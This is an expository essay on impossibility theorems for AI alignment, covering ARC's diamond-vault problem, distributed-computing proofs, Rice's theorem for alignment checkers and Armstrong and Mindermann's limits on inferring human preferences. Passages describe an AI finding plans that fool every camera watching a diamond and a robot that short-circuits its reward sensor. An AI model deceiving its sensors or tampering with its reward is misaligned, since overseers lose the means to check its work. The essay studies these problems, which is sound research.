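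This holds because the scheme's output depends only on its inputs and any random choices it makes. These have the same probabilities in A and in B, so each output does too. In situation A, the scheme therefore has probability a of giving an output that would be acceptable in A, and probability b of giving one that would be acceptable in B. No output is acceptable in both situations, so a + b is at most 1.

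It follows that a or b is at most 1/2, so the scheme fails at least half the time in one of the situations. Tossing a coin to choose between an answer that suits A and one that suits B achieves exactly 1/2, so nobody can improve the bound. A scheme that receives one fixed input and makes no random choices gives the same output in both situations, so it always fails in at least one. The proof also works for more than two situations. If ten give the same inputs and no two share an acceptable output, any scheme fails at least 90% of the time in one of them.

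The proof holds however sophisticated the scheme is and however long it computes. More data of the same kind would not help, because if a single observation has the same distribution in A and B, so does a batch of a million independent observations, and the lemma applies to the whole batch. Statisticians say that whatever differs between A and B is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

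More data does help if the two situations produce inputs that are nearly but not exactly the same. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the exact rule for a test that decides which of two distributions produced the data. The probabilities of its two errors add up to at least the overlap of the distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no outcomes. For example, suppose two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, with one centred on 0 and the other on 0.01. With 100 observations the overlap is about 0.96, so the best test is hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 it is about 0.62, and with a million it is less than one in a million.

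Statisticians use such pairs to prove that a problem needs a certain amount of data, and call this Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the method as finding two values that are far apart but produce almost the same data. A method that could estimate both values accurately could also tell them apart, but the data are too similar for that. Anyone diagnosing a failed scheme needs to know whether the data are identical or only almost identical, because a bigger dataset may fix the second problem.

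The lemma also requires that no output be acceptable in both situations. If designers accept "I can't tell" in both, a scheme can always succeed by giving that answer. A vault could meet such a standard by sounding an alarm whenever the evidence is ambiguous, though some of those alarms would be false.

The lemma limits a scheme's performance in the worse of the two situations, not its average performance. If A occurs 99% of the time, a scheme that always gives the answer for A is right 99% of the time. It still fails ARC's worst-case standard. Other designers might accept it, but they would need a reason to believe the 99% figure, which the scheme's inputs cannot provide because they are the same in A and B.

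### Two cameras and a diamond

An ARC researcher has used a toy version of the vault that fits in a truth table. Two cameras watch the diamond, and a single hack affects both. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked the cameras.

| Diamond present? | Cameras hacked? | Camera 1 shows a diamond? | Camera 2 shows a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
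| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An unhacked vault with a diamond and a hacked vault without one give the same readings, but the question "Is the diamond there?" has opposite answers for the two. By the lemma, any scheme that uses only the readings is wrong at least half the time in one of these vaults. A hacked vault that still contains its diamond also gives the same readings, but a scheme asked only this question can answer correctly for both vaults with diamonds, because the answer is the same.

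Schemes for eliciting latent knowledge may also look inside the predictor, but in a simple toy world the lemma defeats even a scheme that can read every variable. Suppose the predictor has two internal variables, u and v, and predicts that each camera will show a diamond if u or v is true. One variable stands for the diamond and the other for the hack, but neither is labeled. Swapping u and v leaves both cameras' formulas unchanged, so a predictor that uses u for the diamond looks the same as one that uses v for it. When u is true and v is false, the diamond is there according to the first predictor and gone according to the second.

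Now suppose that a thief has to hack each camera separately.

| Diamond present? | Which cameras are hacked? | Camera 1 shows a diamond? | Camera 2 shows a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Neither | No | No |
| No | Only camera 1 | Yes | No |
| No | Only camera 2 | No | Yes |
| No | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Neither, one or both | Yes | Yes |

If only one camera shows a diamond, a scheme can now conclude that the diamond is gone and that somebody has hacked that camera. The predictor is also no longer symmetric, because the variable for the diamond appears in both formulas and each variable for a hack appears in only one. A scheme with access to the formulas can therefore tell the diamond variable from the hack variables. But a scheme that has only the readings still fails, because a thief who hacks both cameras produces the same readings as a real diamond.

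The second camera helps less the more often the two hacks occur together. Suppose that the diamond is there half the time and that each camera has a 1% chance of being hacked, whether or not the diamond is there. When both cameras show a diamond, the chance that it has gone is about 1 in 10,000 if the hacks are independent. If they always occur together, the chance is about 1 in 100, and the toy world is equivalent to the original one. In ARC's story, nobody can count on the hacks being independent, because the AI searches for plans that look good on every camera at once.

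Christiano and colleagues recommend setting up many independent sensors, such as cameras that watch each other, but they are not satisfied with relying on this because sufficiently complex plans might defeat all the sensors. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

Even when two cameras disagree, what we can conclude depends on which situations can occur. If something can block a camera's view and only one camera shows a diamond, somebody may have hacked that camera, or the diamond may be there and the other camera can't see it.

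Anyone who proves a result about a toy world should also look for what the toy world leaves out. For example, a real diamond presses down on its pedestal, unlike a hacked camera's image of one. A predictor that models the pedestal would treat the two variables differently, and a scheme might use that difference to tell them apart. The proof would apply to the real vault only if no such difference existed there either.

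### A hundred proofs with one idea

Researchers in distributed computing, the study of separate programs that have to coordinate, have used indistinguishable situations to prove impossibility results since the 1970s. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Nancy Lynch (1989) describes setting out to read all the impossibility proofs in her field and sort them by the ideas they used. She counted more than 100 without searching exhaustively, and concluded that all of them rest on the limits of local knowledge. Each process, or running program, can react only to what it sees, so it behaves the same way in any two situations that look the same to it. The literature kept growing, and Fich and Ruppert (2003) titled a later survey *Hundreds of impossibility results for distributed computing*.

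Lynch begins with a 1976 result by Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard. Two processes share a resource that only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. They communicate through a single variable, and in one step a process can read it, do a calculation and write a new value. If fairness doesn't matter, the variable needs only two values, "free" and "busy". But then one process might keep getting the printer while the other waits forever. Cremers and Hibbard wanted every process that requests the printer to get a turn eventually. Their best solution used three values, and they proved that two are not enough.

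They assumed that some algorithm manages with two values and derived a contradiction:

1. Run the algorithm several times, with the processes making requests and taking steps in different orders, and note the value of the variable at the end of each run.
2. There are only two values, so many different situations must leave the variable with the same value.
3. A check of the cases shows that two of these situations must be incompatible. For example, process 1 may be in the same state, and the variable may have the same value, whether process 2 is using the printer or has not requested it.
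4. If process 2 has made no request, process 1 must eventually start printing without any help from process 2. If process 2 is using the printer, process 1 must wait.
5. Process 1 sees the same thing in both situations and does the same thing, so it breaks a rule in one of them.

Another proof in the survey combines several indistinguishable situations. Three processes, p, q and r, each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on a value. If all the working processes start with the same value, they must choose it. One process may be faulty and may send different messages to the other two. The proof that no algorithm can guarantee agreement uses an imaginary ring of six processes, p0, q0, r0, p1, q1 and r1, with r1 next to p0, where the number is each process's starting value.

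- To p0 and q0, the ring looks like a system of three in which both start with 0 and r is faulty. They must both choose 0.
- To q1 and r1, it looks like a system of three in which both start with 1 and p is faulty. They must both choose 1.
- To r1 and p0, it looks like a system of three in which q is faulty. They must agree with each other.

But r1 has chosen 1 and p0 has chosen 0. The ring is hypothetical, and its only purpose is to combine three requirements that are each reasonable but that no algorithm can meet at once.

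### Defining the problem first

Lynch stresses that these proofs forced researchers to say what problem they were solving. Edsger Dijkstra and others had published algorithms for sharing a resource, but they had no formal model, and each paper seemed to solve a slightly different problem. A designer can often work without one, but Cremers and Hibbard wanted to prove something about all possible algorithms, so they had to describe exactly which programs they allowed and which behaviour counted as correct.

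They could easily define the rule that only one process may use the resource at a time, but had more trouble defining progress and fairness. No algorithm can guarantee progress if processes may stop halfway through, or guarantee every process a turn if one may keep the resource forever. An algorithm that controls when processes make requests can satisfy the rules by preventing all requests. Lynch warns that a problem statement that is too strong can make the task impossible for trivial reasons, while one that is too weak allows trivial solutions.

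The same mistakes are easy to make in alignment. If a reporter had to answer questions about which the predictor had no information, a proof of impossibility would be easy and useless. ARC avoids this by counting only failures in which the predictor had the information to answer correctly. Requiring only that a reporter avoid false answers would be too weak, because a reporter that never answered would meet the requirement.

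A proof can also reveal assumptions that nobody had noticed. Lynch and two colleagues proved that a limited number of different packet headers is not enough to deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. Practitioners seemed to find this result natural. But the proof assumed that, in the best case, a bounded number of packets is enough to deliver each message. This looked like a technicality until other researchers found an algorithm that works without it. The algorithm is impractical because it uses more and more packets for each later message, so the network keeps slowing down, but it shows that the theorem needs the assumption. Lynch doubts that a network designer would have thought of that assumption.

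Small changes in what counts as success can matter just as much. Lynch describes a class of tasks for n processes in a ring that take at least on the order of n log n messages on average, even if the algorithm makes random choices, as long as it never makes an error. If it may occasionally be wrong, on the order of n messages is enough.

In her retrospective *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that the result about two values excited her because comparable results for ordinary, single-process algorithms were very hard to prove, and still are. Distributed systems make such proofs easier because each process has only local information.

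This difference helps explain why ARC could give a clear argument about training data but has no theorem about eliciting latent knowledge in general. Answers from people who can be fooled lack the information needed to distinguish the truth from what people believe. A reporter that reads the predictor may have all the information it needs, but many of ARC's counterexamples to penalties depend on how much computation it takes to use that information, a difficulty the lemma does not cover.

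The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts impossibility theorems by mechanism into deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. The indistinguishability category includes limits on inferring people's preferences, the subject of the no-free-lunch theorems about planners and reward functions.

### Reduction to an unsolvable problem

Lynch advises anyone trying to prove a task impossible to first try showing that a solution would also solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, is a famous example. It covers properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is aligned, and that a program that runs forever without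 producing any output does not count as aligned. To find out whether some program P ever finishes, write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then behaves like an aligned AI. The new program is aligned if P finishes and runs forever if it doesn't. The checker's verdict would reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every P. If running forever does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned AI in place of the aligned one.

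Restricting which programs are allowed avoids this problem. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always halt. A feed-forward neural network already does, because it passes data through a fixed series of layers. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is infeasible in practice, since 100 bits already allow about 10³⁰ inputs. An option that needs less computation is a filter that runs a judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with an accepted one. This guarantees only what the judge checks, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. If an agent calls the network in a loop, halting is also no longer guaranteed unless a counter limits the loop.

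Such results count against a general procedure that could certify any system for open-ended use. They do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a verifier which finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, so misalignment can hide in the rest. This follows from the lemma if the verifier only runs the system and observes its behaviour, because two systems may behave identically in every case it observes and differ elsewhere. But a verifier that reads the code can conclude, for example, that a program whose only instruction is to print 0 will do so for every one of infinitely many inputs. Rice's theorem also applies to verifiers that read code, but it rules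 out only those that are right about every program. A verifier may still certify some programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest.

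## No-free-lunch theorems for inferring values from behaviour

Nobody can write down everything that people want, so some designers hope that an AI could infer it from what people do. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Unlike an AI that only copied people, one with the right reward function could help them do better than they manage alone. Researchers have tried several versions, and each gets people's preferences wrong in a different way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace these failures to a single cause and prove that an obvious way of removing it does not work.

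### Errors that look like wishes

Suppose Maria wants to exercise in the evenings but watches television on nine evenings out of ten. The earliest methods assume that people act optimally, and look for the reward function under which their behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Such a method would conclude that Maria wants to watch television. Economists make a similar assumption when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann say this assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that people who miss a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

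Later methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Maria's ratio of nine to one then implies that television is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than exercise. In this model, the better action is always more likely, so the model cannot represent somebody who usually does the worse thing. Another hundred evenings with the same ratio would only strengthen the inference that she values television more.

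Other researchers, such as Owain Evans and colleagues, model particular biases. They infer people's preferences together with their short-sightedness or their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. That might work for Maria if television tempts her because it is pleasant straight away. But suppose she stays at home because she wrongly believes that the gym closes at six. A designer whose model includes only impatience would have to attribute her evenings to impatience or to her tastes. The designer could add false beliefs, then forgetfulness, then loss aversion, but psychologists have described hundreds of biases. Adding them one by one puts the designer in the same position as Beta with his list of exceptional polyhedra.

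According to Armstrong and Mindermann, all these methods have to guess how a person's planning departs from rationality. Each method assumes that people make no errors, only random errors, or only errors of a few listed kinds. It treats any other error as a preference.

Christiano reaches the same conclusion using the easiest version of the problem he can construct. He assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this "easy goal inference problem" wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only let an AI match their decisions. To improve on them, the AI has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". More accurate predictions would not help to choose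 an error model, because the table already predicts everything the person would do. He thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

A natural fix is for the AI to learn both the person's way of planning and their reward function from the data, instead of guessing how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern this fix.

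### Every reward function fits every policy

Their setting has four ingredients:

- A policy, written π, gives the action that the person takes in each state of the world.
- A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1.
- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. It describes how somebody with those wants would act, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders.
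- A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, which means that a person with that planner and that reward function would behave exactly as this one does.

The theorems also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and knows how the world responds to each action. Such an observer could learn nothing new by watching more behaviour. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy can describe somebody who remembers and learns.

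Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

The paper calls this proof trivial. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

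Two compatible pairs with different reward functions are indistinguishable, so the lemma about indistinguishable situations applies to them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the same limit for systems that learn a person's preferences from a passive record.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Even if the observer knows that Maria's planner makes only random mistakes, her choices reveal only the differences between the values of her options, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows exactly how much ambiguity remains when the observer also knows how the world works and how heavily she discounts the future. The data then determine the reward function up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Adding that number to Maria's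 reward when she enters the state and subtracting it when she leaves doesn't change her behaviour, because the two changes cancel over time.

This ambiguity does little harm as long as the world stays the same, because the altered reward function recommends the same actions as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observers could resolve it by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments. The ambiguity they identify is worse because it allows reward functions that recommend opposite actions, and it remains however many environments the observer has seen.

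### Maria at home and at the gym

Suppose Maria can be in two states, at home or at the gym, and in each she can stay or go to the other place. She is now completely predictable, staying when she is at home and leaving when she is at the gym. The table gives four reward functions.

| State and action | Does she do it? | Rational Maria | Anti-rational Maria | Indifferent Maria | Tempted Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
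| At home, stay | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| At home, go to the gym | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the gym, stay | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At the gym, go home | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward function comes with its own planner:

- Rational Maria takes the action with the highest reward. She wants exactly what she gets.
- Anti-rational Maria takes the action with the lowest reward. She hates everything she does and does it anyway.
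- Indifferent Maria has no preferences. Her planner returns the rule "stay at home and leave the gym" for any reward function.
- Tempted Maria wants to exercise, but her planner adds 2 to the reward of any action that leaves her at home before it picks the highest. At home, staying scores 2 and going scores 0. At the gym, leaving scores 2 and staying scores 1.

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, but an AI designed to help Maria should act differently depending on which is true. It should leave her at home if she is rational and get her to the gym if she is anti-rational or tempted. If she is indifferent, nothing it does matters to her.

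Most people would say that tempted Maria is the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three pairs degenerate, because anybody can construct them from a policy without knowing anything about the person. Experiments don't rule them out. Suppose someone takes away Maria's television and she starts staying at the gym. The policy now covers more states, but anybody can still use it to construct a new rational Maria who likes the gym only when there is no television at home.

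Anti-rational Maria is contrived, but ordinary motives can also be exact opposites. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet, although he has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. She acts rationally in both cases, but her reward function in one is the negative of her reward function in the other.

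### Half of the worst possible loss

An AI that cannot tell which reward function is right might still look for a safe compromise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how safe a compromise can be. It measures loss by regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could have earned.

Suppose an AI controls Maria's movements for ten steps, starting at home, and is unsure whether she is rational or anti-rational. If it leaves her at home and she is rational, it earns 10, the maximum. If she is anti-rational, it earns −10, when it could have earned 0 by taking her to the gym and keeping her there. Its regret is therefore either 0 or 10. If it keeps her at home for five steps and then moves her to the gym for the other five, it earns 5 or −5, and its regret is 5 in both cases. No other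 plan has a smaller worst-case regret.

The general proof takes a few lines:

1. Pick any reward function R. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn under R, and m the lowest.
2. Whatever policy the AI follows, it earns some total G under R. If R is right, its regret is M − G.
3. If −R is right, the AI earns −G and the best policy earns −m, so its regret is G − m.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
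5. No policy can have a regret greater than M − m under R or −R. Choose the R for which M − m is largest. The AI's worst-case regret is then at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have.

Everitt and colleagues proved this for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they pair R with 1 − R instead of −R. In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest possible reading. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether this reading is false and it should do something else, such as bake cakes, or whether the reward for baking cakes is false and standing in the shower really is good. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted signal of the behaviour that would be best for them.

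The bound is less alarming than it may sound because it concerns the worst case and assumes that any reward function might be right. Everitt and colleagues do not find it surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the signal has no connection to the truth. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later proved a similar result for sufficiently varied sets of reward functions. In its example, an agent can do no better than alternate between two states, losing half of the attainable value. An agent that hedges may lose only half, but one that fully pursues a single reward function can lose everything if the opposite one is right, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal".

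### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Theorem 1 relies on an implausible planner. When implausible theories fit the data, scientists normally apply Occam's razor, preferring the simplest theory. This would eliminate the degenerate pairs if they were much more complicated than the pair in which Maria is tempted.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument compares every compatible pair with the policy itself:

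1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the policy π. A short routine can apply p to R and output π, so describing π takes hardly more bits than describing this pair.
2. Other short routines turn π into each degenerate pair. For the rational agent, give reward 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. For the anti-rational agent, put a minus sign in front of both. For the indifferent agent, combine a planner that always returns π with a reward function that is always 0.
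3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, where c is a constant that covers the cost of these routines.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 500, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,500.

A second result is that reversing a compatible pair gives another compatible pair of about the same complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does what p would do with the opposite reward function, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is. Reversing a pair adds two minus signs, and reversing it again removes them, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. In the reversed version of tempted Maria, she wants to avoid exercise and her planning fails in just the way that keeps her at home.

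Changing the definition of simplicity helps little. Designers could penalise computation time as well as length, as ARC did with its reporters. This would count against the rational agent, whose reward function looks slow because it runs the whole policy again to check each action. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to make the other two degenerate pairs almost as fast if planners may read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would favour the indifferent agent, whose reward function is trivial, while limiting only the planner's would favour the rational agent, whose planner just picks the action with the highest reward. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that splits the states into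 two groups, using the indifferent agent in one and the rational agent in the other, could still meet the requirement.

### What is proved and what is argued

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | Proved | Any planner may occur |
| Every policy has at least half of the maximum worst-case regret | Proved | Any reward function may be right, and the data do not narrow them down |
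| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved | The programming language can do the conversions cheaply |
| Reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most c bits | Proved | The programming language can do the reversal cheaply |
| The pair that people would endorse is well above the minimum | Conjectured | Facts about people and how they judge each other |

The results about complexity depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs tempted Maria and every other pair takes billions of bits, so choosing the simplest pair would select her. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which their basic operations take short programs. Most ordinary languages would qualify. But nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave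 the acceptable size of c to intuition.

The size of c matters a great deal because a simplicity prior, the usual formal version of Occam's razor, gives a theory that takes K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so 20 bits make a difference of about a million to one. If tempted Maria were the simplest pair by only 20 bits, the prior would very strongly favour that pair, although the degenerate pairs would still count as near the minimum. To conclude that simplicity misleads an AI, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that the pair people would endorse is not close to the simplest. They argue informally for this claim, which they call Conjecture 9.

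They begin by describing how much detail such a pair would have to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full description of a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

But a pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest one available, because the behaviour it explains is complicated too. Maria may act as she does because she has certain wants and weaknesses. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might then compute her actions from those wants and weaknesses. The degenerate pairs would have to contain the same program inside π, and would be slightly longer than the true pair.

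Armstrong and Mindermann address this possibility better with their other arguments. They point out that people disagree about what is rational even when they agree about what somebody did. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of a famous gambling puzzle, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect how people assess their own values. Choosing a planner and a reward function therefore seems to take information that the behaviour doesn't contain. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they consider indicative but not proof.

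These arguments make the conjecture plausible. The disagreements also suggest there may be no single correct pair. Christiano has a related worry that progress in cognitive science might show the question was never well defined.

The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if tempted Maria were the simplest explanation, her twin would be only a few bits more complex. Under a strict simplicity prior, those few bits could still decide between them, but they would come from the programming language. With no change in Maria, a language with a built-in command for picking the smallest number, and none for the largest, would tend to make the reversed pair simpler.

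### A theorem that a prior does overcome

Such results became known as "no free lunch" theorems through Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). The paper covers algorithms that search a large but finite set for its best point by testing one point at a time. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm that never tests the same point twice performs equally well. For example, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds the highest point no faster on average than one that descends.

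A small case shows why. Three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. An algorithm opens two boxes and succeeds if it finds a 1. Whichever two it opens, both contain a 0 in two of the eight arrangements, so every algorithm succeeds three times out of four. Choosing the second box after seeing what the first contains does not help, because an open box reveals nothing about the closed ones. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states more generally that if an algorithm beats blind random search on some set of problems, it must do worse than random search, on average, on all the others.

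In real problems, what you have seen usually tells you something about what you haven't. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally well on a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the points leaves the set unchanged. They think sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. Wolpert and Macready warn, however, that a problem's structure helps only if the designer knows it and builds it into the algorithm.

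A general preference for simplicity can partly replace such knowledge. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave simple functions more weight than complicated ones and proved that some algorithms then do better than others. The gain is small because some simple functions are very hard to search. For example, if a function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, and that point is equally likely to be any of a million, finding it takes about 500,000 tests on average. They note that simplicity helps much more in predicting sequences and learning from labelled examples.

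In all these problems, a simplicity prior makes predictions about untested points, and testing them can show the predictions were wrong. But the pairs compatible with Maria's policy agree about everything she would ever do. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds never change. If an AI starts out judging tempted Maria three times as likely as rational Maria, it will still do so after watching her for a lifetime. So the prior has to be right from the start, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that simplicity does not make it right.

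### The reviewers' objections

Three reviewers assessed a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, which published their comments. One praised the paper's quality, originality and significance. The other two raised objections that help show how much the paper establishes.

One reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. This objection does not affect Theorem 1, which holds however people behave. It does apply to Conjecture 9, which is partly about people and which the paper supports only with other researchers' findings.

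The same reviewer said that existing methods may not recover the true reward function but still perform well enough, with some guarantees. That is true if the aim is to do a task as well as an expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that training AI models on people's judgements of which outputs are better can produce useful policies, even though the data only partly identify the reward. The theorems matter when an AI is supposed to do better than people, because it then has to decide which of their choices to overrule.

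Another reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem. The reviewer thought it had taken little work to adapt their proof from an unknown corruption of the reward signal to an unknown way of planning. The comparison seems fair, and the reply to the review did not change the reviewer's mind on this point. As the reviewer recommended, the published paper credits Everitt and colleagues with the regret bound and presents the results about simplicity as its main contribution.

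The reviewer also criticised the argument about simplicity. The draft assumed, without justification, that the endorsed pair contains a lot of information that the policy lacks. It put no upper limit on the constant c, and the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c. An explanation of the assumption persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. The published version presents the claim as a conjecture but still gives no numerical limit for c.

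### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics has degenerate pairs too, such as an initially empty universe and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. By the same reasoning, such pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest correct theory. If the argument showed that Occam's razor fails for values, it would seem to show that the razor fails for physics too, and few physicists would accept that.

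*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that in physics, if two theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which you use. The theory that Maria is rational and the theory that she is tempted also make the same predictions, but an AI trying to satisfy her preferences has to choose between them, and a wrong choice harms her.

The answer works for prediction. But physicists also ask what would have happened under different initial conditions, and a law that merely lists events gives absurd answers. A defender of the theorems can reply that physicists often test such answers by experiment, and that Maria's policy already includes everything she would do in other circumstances. Even that full policy doesn't determine her values. This makes inferring values harder than physics, though it doesn't show that the simplest account of her values is wrong.

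### Looking inside the person

The theorems treat a person as a black box. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside Alice's brain would reveal her motive in the poker example, provided that somebody already knows which parts represent the cards, Bob's manner and the chance of winning. She wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she expects to win, and she wants Bob if she estimates them from his manner and calls because she expects to lose.

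In a 2020 talk, Armstrong showed how much depends on such knowledge. He drew a diagram of an agent in which observations feed into knowledge, knowledge influences preferences, and the two together determine actions. He then erased the labels and rewrote them with "knowledge" and "preferences" swapped, and they fitted the diagram just as well. The researcher Daniel Filan objected that people mean more by a preference than anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary. He said that each assumption about how preferences work eliminates a huge number of possibilities, but that the loose assumptions in his diagram did not eliminate nearly enough.

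Even a complete description of a machine can leave open what it values. The essay *humans have no values* describes a hypothetical machine whose whole program is to press button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then to press button 1 until the outsider presses X again. The same program fits three accounts of what the machine wants. Perhaps it wants to press button 0, and X forces it to stop, as brain surgery against a patient's will might. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X frees it from an unwanted duty. Or X may change what it enjoys.

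### People do read each other's wishes

The most natural objection is that people infer values from behaviour all the time. Maria's friends can tell that she would like to exercise more, and they mostly agree with one another. If such inference were impossible, this would be a mystery.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to her friends as well. Her friends succeed because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and they did not learn all of these by observing behaviour. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are claims about the planner or the reward function that observed behaviour could never establish, and they let an observer prefer one compatible pair to another. David Hume similarly argued that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

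Maria's saying that she wishes she exercised more would not settle what she wants, because speaking is an action and her policy already includes it. A rational Maria who enjoys both television and complaining about it would say the same thing. Her friends believe her because they assume that people are usually sincere about such things. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists direct and reliable statements of preference among the things that can distinguish worlds that otherwise look the same, but Maria's behaviour alone does not show that her statements are reliable.

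People find it hard to notice these assumptions because judging others comes so easily. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. An observer who only wants predictions can use any compatible pair. Armstrong's talk gives an example of the assumptions entering unnoticed. A programmer writes a filter to remove clickbait, sees that it has removed a good article, and fixes what looks like a bug. It was a bug only because the programmer judged the article worth reading, and the fix added that judgement to the filter. This usually works because the programmer and the users have similar values.

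The theorems defeat schemes that rely only on behaviour and, if Conjecture 9 is right, schemes that add only a preference for simplicity. They do not defeat a scheme that makes a correct assumption about how people plan or what they want. The methods that misread Maria made false assumptions about how people plan. Removing those assumptions and collecting more data would not repair the methods, but finding better assumptions might. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. The agreement among Maria's friends gives some reason for that hope, since it suggests that people already share assumptions that work reasonably well on each other.

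## Which extra assumptions make values inferable again

An impossibility theorem holds only while all of its premises do, so designers can look for a way round it by dropping them one at a time. The no-free-lunch theorem about planners and reward functions has three premises:

1. The observer has nothing to go on except the person's behaviour.
2. The person may have any planner.
3. The person may have any reward function.

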